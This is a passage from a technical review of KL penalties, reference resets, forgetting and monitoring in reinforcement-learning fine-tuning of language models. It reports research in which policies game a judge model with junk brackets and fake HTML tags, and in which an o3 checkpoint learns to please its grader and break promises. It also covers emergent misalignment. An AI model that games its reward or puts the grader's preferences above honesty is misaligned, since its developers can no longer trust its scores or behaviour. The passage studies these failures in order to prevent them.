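Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule-based check of the answer, and the other was a score from a small language model given the response and the correct answer. Both also included some reward for formatting. The table shows the share of test problems answered correctly.

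| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | Fixed reference | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With a rule-based reward, the penalty lowered accuracy or made no difference. With a judge model and no penalty, the larger policy could barely solve the problems by the end. Policies trained this way filled their answers with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's score. A fixed reference prevented most of the damage at 1.5 billion parameters but little of it at 0.5 billion. The researchers did not tune the coefficient for these runs, so a better value might have helped more. They also did not try resets in this setting, where hacking was most severe.

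### Why loosening the anchor sometimes improved quality

Resets weaken the anchor to the initial model, since K converged rounds are equivalent to dividing the coefficient by K. They still reduced reward hacking in summarization, partly because the runs were short and the coefficients large. With β at 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, a 1,500-step run ends in its eighth period, where the equivalent fixed coefficient is about 0.04. This is within the range that Ackermann and colleagues tried for the fixed reference, so the experiment compared two ways of reaching similar end points.

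The large coefficient also keeps the policy very close to the initial model at first, where the reward model is most accurate. A coefficient that starts high and falls in stages gives the same slow start. It beat a constant coefficient but did worse than resets, so the slow start probably explains only some of the gain from resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to each new reference holding the policy in the good region it has just found.

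After 10,000 steps, the same schedule would be in its fiftieth period, with an equivalent coefficient of 0.006, a fifth of the smallest fixed value tested for that model. If the gold score eventually falls with drift, as it did in the 2022 runs, resets could postpone the fall without preventing it. No experiment has used resets for long enough, with an independent measure of quality, to test this.

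Reward quality also seems to matter. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the AlpacaFarm procedure three times at 1.5 billion parameters, training a new starting model and a new reward model each time.

| Training | First run | Second run | Third run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| Reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |

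Resets did best in the third run, which had the most accurate reward model, and worst in the other two. This fits the theory, in which every reset applies the reward's consistent errors again. Three runs are too few to establish the pattern, but it is consistent with the more cautious choice of keeping the initial model as the reference when the reward is easy to exploit, until a more reliable measure than the reward shows that the policy has improved.

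The AlpacaFarm runs were also shorter than the summarization runs. They lasted 500 steps for the smallest and largest models and 1,000 for the middle one, and early stopping shortened them further. With a reset every 200 steps, the 3-billion-parameter model had at most two. Its result may mean that resets take time to help rather than that they fail on general instructions.

All the models in these comparisons had at most 3 billion parameters. The gold standard was always another model, so a policy could raise both its proxy and gold scores by exploiting errors the two models share. The experiments left out averaged references and penalties against two anchors at once, so they don't show whether a slowly moving reference would combine the strengths of the initial model and recent checkpoints as anchors.

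### Using the initial model to correct the policy

Another approach keeps the initial model frozen but uses it as an editor. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, argue that a KL penalty opposes every departure from the initial model, good or bad. Their method tries to oppose only the bad ones:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. The initial model receives the question and the answer, with instructions to repeat whatever is correct and fix only the mistakes.
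3. The training program scores both versions and discards the correction unless it earns a higher reward.
4. The policy trains on its reward and also learns to imitate the corrections that remain.

The initial model's weights never change, but the text it produces depends on what the policy writes. If the policy solves a problem in a way the initial model never would, the initial model can still copy that solution unchanged.

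Ma and colleagues tested their corrections with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and programming. Reward levelled off with a fixed KL penalty and collapsed without one. With the corrections, reward kept rising, as did the KL divergence from the initial model. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose a learning rate high enough that training with the fixed penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty until training was stable. The conditions of the comparison therefore suited their method.

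The programming results are more convincing because they include separate tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model averaged 25.2% on four benchmarks before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO, and 33.0% after training with DAPO plus corrections, which took 48% longer.

The method offers much less protection against a flawed reward, because it uses the same reward to choose which corrections to keep. Suppose a reward model scores long answers too highly. The program would then discard a correction that removes padding, because it lowers the score, and keep one that adds padding as an example to imitate. The higher dialogue rewards are therefore not evidence that the answers improved. A developer worried about reward hacking would have to choose the corrections with a different reward model or a human check.

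### Later checkpoints may aim to please the grader

Beyond the particular exploits discussed so far, a model can develop a general tendency to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested for it in checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

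A reward-seeking model is normally indistinguishable from one that does what its developers intend, because the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers told the two apart by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

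| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 programming evaluations with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the model became more likely to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though by how much varied between evaluations. The results changed little when the documents described a conflict between the preferences of two other authorities.

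The study did not compare anchors, so any conclusion about them is an inference. If reward-seeking grows during a run, a recent checkpoint has more of it than the initial model. Each reset would then copy that reward-seeking into the reference, and an averaged anchor would absorb it more gradually.

Keeping the initial model as the reference might not stop a model from learning to please the grader. A KL penalty compares the two models' responses to the training prompts, where pleasing the grader and following the developers' intentions usually produce the same text. When they do, the penalty can't favor either motive. Before making a checkpoint the new reference, a developer could test it against the current one by fine-tuning a copy of each on about 20 million tokens of invented documents. A large difference between the two would be a reason to keep the older reference.

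## Measuring and restoring what the starting model could do

A policy can stay close to its initial model on the training prompts and still lose abilities or safety behaviour elsewhere. Developers therefore need to separately track KL divergence on the training prompts, KL divergence on other prompts, and scores on held-out tests.

### How a small divergence can hide a large loss

Suppose developers train a model on mathematics with a penalty for diverging from the initial model, and the KL divergence on mathematics prompts stays at 0.02 nats. Training also makes the model more compliant, so its refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 95% to 60%. The forward KL on those requests is 0.33 nats, but the penalty doesn't include it because the training set contains no harmful requests.

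Measuring the KL on a broader set of prompts may not reveal the change either. If 10 of 1,000 general prompts are harmful requests and nothing else has changed, the average KL is only 0.003 nats. A direct test of refusals would show the full 35-point drop.

A large divergence can also be harmless. If the policy starts every answer with a phrase that the initial model used 1% of the time, the reverse KL is at least 4.6 nats, even if the answers are otherwise just as good.

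The KL divergence does limit how far a score can fall, provided developers measure it on the right prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that, for a test scored from 0 to 1, amounts to

fall in average score ≤ √(K/2),

where K is the forward KL over whole responses to that test's prompts. In the refusal example, 0.33 nats allows a fall of up to 41 points, and the actual fall was 35. At 2 nats or more, the bound permits any fall at all. A KL measured on the training prompts gives no such guarantee for other tasks unless their prompts are similar.

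### Why training on the model's own samples limits forgetting

Reinforcement learning can stay fairly close to the initial model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, using no KL penalty in either. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained many models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. As the language models learned a new task, reinforcement learning left their scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

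The difference arises because a task usually has many good solutions. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. The initial model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards both answers equally can double the probability of each, which gives a reverse KL of 0.69 nats from the initial model. If every supervised fine-tuning example uses B, the model shifts to answering only B, and the reverse KL is 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from its starting point, under idealized conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet.

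To find out what predicts forgetting, researchers trained a small image classifier on two tasks and then fine-tuned it on only one. The forward KL from the initial model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In experiments with language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

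They also chose training labels that kept the classifier as close as possible to its initial version. With these labels, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the solution a model learns than on the algorithm that produces it.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter model for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. A negative loss is a small improvement.

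| Model | Trained task | Supervised: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
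| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The GRPO runs in the table penalized divergence from the initial model, with β = 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed this penalty, the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's advantage estimates also forgot little in most cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on fresh samples from the current policy is the main protection against forgetting.

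Those samples can be slightly out of date. Supervised fine-tuning on correct responses that the policy generated at the start of each pass through the data caused little or no forgetting. Training only on responses the model had generated before fine-tuning caused severe forgetting. SDFT and SDPO also train on the policy's current responses, which may help explain why they preserved most earlier abilities.

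### Limits of the KL as a predictor

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after fine-tuning on its own initial answers to knowledge questions, with a forward KL of only 3.0. When trained instead with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, it lost 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9. A developer therefore cannot assume that a KL threshold that is safe for one task is safe for another.

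Results from 2026 are mixed. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning again produced the largest KL and the most forgetting, while GRPO produced little of either. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues found that reinforcement learning retained more than supervised fine-tuning despite a larger KL. It also preserved about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for the task, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning. Their setup makes this an imperfect test of the earlier result, because they started reinforcement learning from the supervised model and measured KL on the retention tests.

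How much a model forgets during supervised fine-tuning also depends on where the examples come from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on responses from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot far more, probably because the responses were less like its own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that even correct examples can cause forgetting if the model also learns their style.

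### When reinforcement learning forgets anyway

Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities less well when the new task is far from what the model already does. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulation, and models that read images had severe losses in later experiments.

In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time for 600 steps. After GRPO on medical questions, the smallest model's score on a test of counting objects in pictures fell by 67%. Its reasoning remained fluent but no longer matched the images. Average scores across all tests hid such losses, because other scores rose in the same runs.

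A KL penalty on the training prompts reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With coefficients from 0.001 to 0.01, the largest loss on any test was still 36%. A stronger penalty might have preserved more but reduced learning.

Kumar and colleagues kept the initial model as the anchor but used random tokens as prompts. They gave the model 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens each and stored a summary of its next-token predictions at each position. During training, a penalty kept the policy's predictions on these sequences close to the stored ones. The penalty compared the average meaning of the predicted tokens, so replacing a word with a near-synonym increased it only slightly.

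With this method, the largest loss across the nine combinations of task and model size was 9.1%. The initial model had to run only once, so the method added about 11% to training time, compared with 37% for an ordinary KL penalty.

Real examples from five areas protected the model better than random sequences when there were 320 of each, but random sequences caught up at 640. A set of real examples can miss abilities nobody thought to include. In theory, random sequences cannot fully protect abilities closely related to the new task. Text-only models may need less protection, since four of them forgot much less.

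Luo and colleagues trained image-reading models on five tasks in sequence. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 59.3% on each task just after learning it and 48.5% on the same tasks at the end. With a KL penalty on the current task's prompts, it averaged 58.7% and 52.2%, so it forgot somewhat less. Across three model sizes, however, the penalty reduced learning and did not consistently improve final scores.

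Their own method, CPO, marks the weights that moved most during each task. In later tasks, it penalizes moving those weights away from their values at the end of the previous task. CPO's average fell from 69.7% to 67.3%, while a comparable method without this protection fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. When the researchers marked the same number of weights at random, the final average was 56.2%. A recent anchor can therefore preserve older skills if it holds the right weights in place.

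### Losing skills learned during the run

A long run can also lose abilities that it taught the model earlier, which a comparison with the initial model may not show. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, separate these losses from the gains:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss.

The attained gain is the policy's best success rate so far on each problem minus the initial model's, averaged over problems. The unrecovered loss is that best rate minus the current one. If the policy improved from 20% to 80% on a problem and then fell to 50%, the attained gain on that problem is 60 points and the unrecovered loss is 30, which can't be seen from the net gain of 30 points alone.

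Such losses can occur even with a fixed set of problems, because the policy learns from different problems and responses as it improves. Shen and colleagues collected successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, in their original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced the unrecovered loss in all six settings, including from 7.9 to 3.6 points for a Qwen model on mathematics.

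Mixing in earlier successes during the ordered training also reduced the loss in all six settings. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose in every setting, but single-attempt accuracy rose in three and fell in three. In reinforcement learning, the same kind of replay gave single-attempt accuracy at least comparable to that of ordinary training.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a similar loss in a software-engineering agent. The training program retired tasks that the agent had mastered, so the training scores no longer covered them. When the researchers tested the agent on those tasks again, its average reward had fallen by about 0.1 between steps 350 and 500.

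Part of this loss came from answers that were cut off or in the wrong format, which earned a reward of −1. On one group of tasks, these rose from 3 to 28 of 1,200 attempts. If a solved task earns 1, this increase lowered the average reward by at most 0.04. Practising old tasks would address the lost skill, and a reward for correct formatting would address the cut-off and misformatted answers.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

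Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice about everyday life.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a penalty for diverging from the initial model prevents emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They applied the penalty only on the training data, with a coefficient of 0.1, and compared it with several other defences, including mixing in 5% harmless examples. For these examples, they left out refusals and chose answers that were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under the original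 model.

The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the spread, reducing misaligned answers to the general questions by about 92%, although it never measured those questions directly. It also reduced misaligned answers in the trained subject by about 46%. The study treats this second reduction as a drawback because it shows how much the defence interferes with learning the assigned task.

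How much the KL penalty interfered with learning harmless tasks depended on how unusual the task was. Kaczér and colleagues gave the model algebra problems in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of the task, but with the KL penalty, accuracy stayed between 0% and 1%. With the selected harmless examples, it was 33% to 38%.

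The penalty reduced learning on some tasks but not others. On questions in Faroese, a language with few speakers, it raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. Most of these figures come from single runs. A smaller coefficient might have let the model learn the swapped symbols.

The protection may not last after the penalty ends. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others showing that a little further training without the penalty can bring the misalignment back. A developer who fine-tunes in several stages should therefore test for misalignment after each one.

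### Restoring lost behaviour

The simplest way to restore lost abilities is to average the trained weights with the initial ones, as WARP later did in its interpolation stage. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that averaging gave a better balance between reward and retained abilities than KL penalties with coefficients from 0.05 to 0.2. Its theory suggests that averaging helps most when the old and new tasks are similar, because the two models use compatible features.

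Averaging can also undo part of what the model learned in training. In the image-reading experiments of Kumar and colleagues, it reduced forgetting but lost some of the gain on the new task. It also left larger losses on the worst tests than the random-token penalty did. A developer should therefore test the averaged model on both old and new tasks.

A second option is replay, which mixes old prompts into the new training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the model's own responses to those prompts. When a Qwen model learned a series of tasks without replay, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points. With on-policy replay, they fell by 0.7 points at a 10% replay budget and 2.3 points at a 1% budget. Ordinary replay at the 1% budget lost nearly twice as much. Replaying the model's low-scoring responses did worse than ordinary replay, so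 the quality of the responses still matters.

Distilling from an old checkpoint can restore behaviour that later training has damaged. In *On-Policy Distillation*, the AI company Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which made it worse at following instructions. To repair this, the company had the trained model answer chat prompts and moved its token probabilities towards those of the original Qwen3-8B, which served as a frozen teacher with no extra information in its prompt.

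| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on a mix with 70% documents | 36% | 79% |
| The mixed-data model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed training had lost on instructions, without reducing the new knowledge. It started from the mixed-data model, so the experiment does not show whether distillation alone could repair the much larger loss from training on documents only. The method also trains the model on its own current responses, so it may not easily restore behaviour that the model no longer produces at all.

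Developers have also used this approach between stages of reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says that it addresses forgetting between stages in GLM-5, a large language model. In a long run, developers can use it instead of a constant penalty, letting the policy learn more freely for a while and then restoring specific abilities from a saved checkpoint, though they still have to notice what the policy has lost.

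### A monitoring routine for a long run

Runs that reset the reference model need drift checks. The following routine adds held-out tests and saved scores to those checks. The intervals are starting points, and a run with larger updates needs more frequent checks.

1. **Before training, fix the prompts.** Save the initial model and its responses to separate sets of prompts for the trained task, general use, safety and any other abilities worth protecting.
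2. **Every 50 steps, measure the divergence.** Track both directions of the KL from the initial model, and report the forward KL separately for each set. Add the reverse KL from the last snapshot.
3. **Every 100 steps, run held-out tests.** Report every score, the largest fall, and the share of answers that are cut off or badly formatted. Include tasks that the training program has retired.
4. **After each round of tests, save a checkpoint.** Keep its scores with it, and compare later scores with both the initial model and the best earlier checkpoint.

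The interval is 100 steps because losses can appear quickly. The software agent lost a tenth of a point of reward in 150 steps. If running every test that often is impractical, developers can run a small set every 100 steps and the full set before each reference reset.

Some apparent losses will be due to chance. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Across ten such tests with no real change, the largest apparent drop will typically be about 4 points. Developers should repeat the test with the largest drop, using new responses and preferably new questions, before changing the training run.

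| Readings | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the initial model rises on the trained task only, and other scores hold | The policy is learning the task | Continue |
| KL is small on training prompts but rises on other prompts | The penalty does not cover the affected behaviour | Add those prompts to the penalty or replay |
| KL from the last snapshot is small, but KL from the initial model keeps rising | Small updates are adding up in one direction | Check old abilities before any reference reset |
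| KL from the last snapshot jumps | Training is unstable, or a few tokens distort the estimate | Compare estimators, and return to a saved checkpoint if scores have fallen |
| KL from the initial model is large, but all scores hold | Style has changed, or the tests miss a loss | Read responses and broaden the tests |
| Average KL is small, but one score falls | The average hides a narrow loss, or the format has changed | Measure KL on that test's prompts and inspect the failures |
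| A score is above the initial model's but below an earlier checkpoint's | The policy has lost a skill it learned during the run | Replay past successes or distil from that checkpoint |

As with DINOv3's image features, the best checkpoint to repair from is one that still does well on the test the policy now fails. If refusals have declined since the start of the run, the initial model can serve as the teacher on harmful requests. If the policy learned to debug programs by step 2,000 and lost that skill by step 5,000, a checkpoint from around step 2,000 may restore it, but the initial model cannot.
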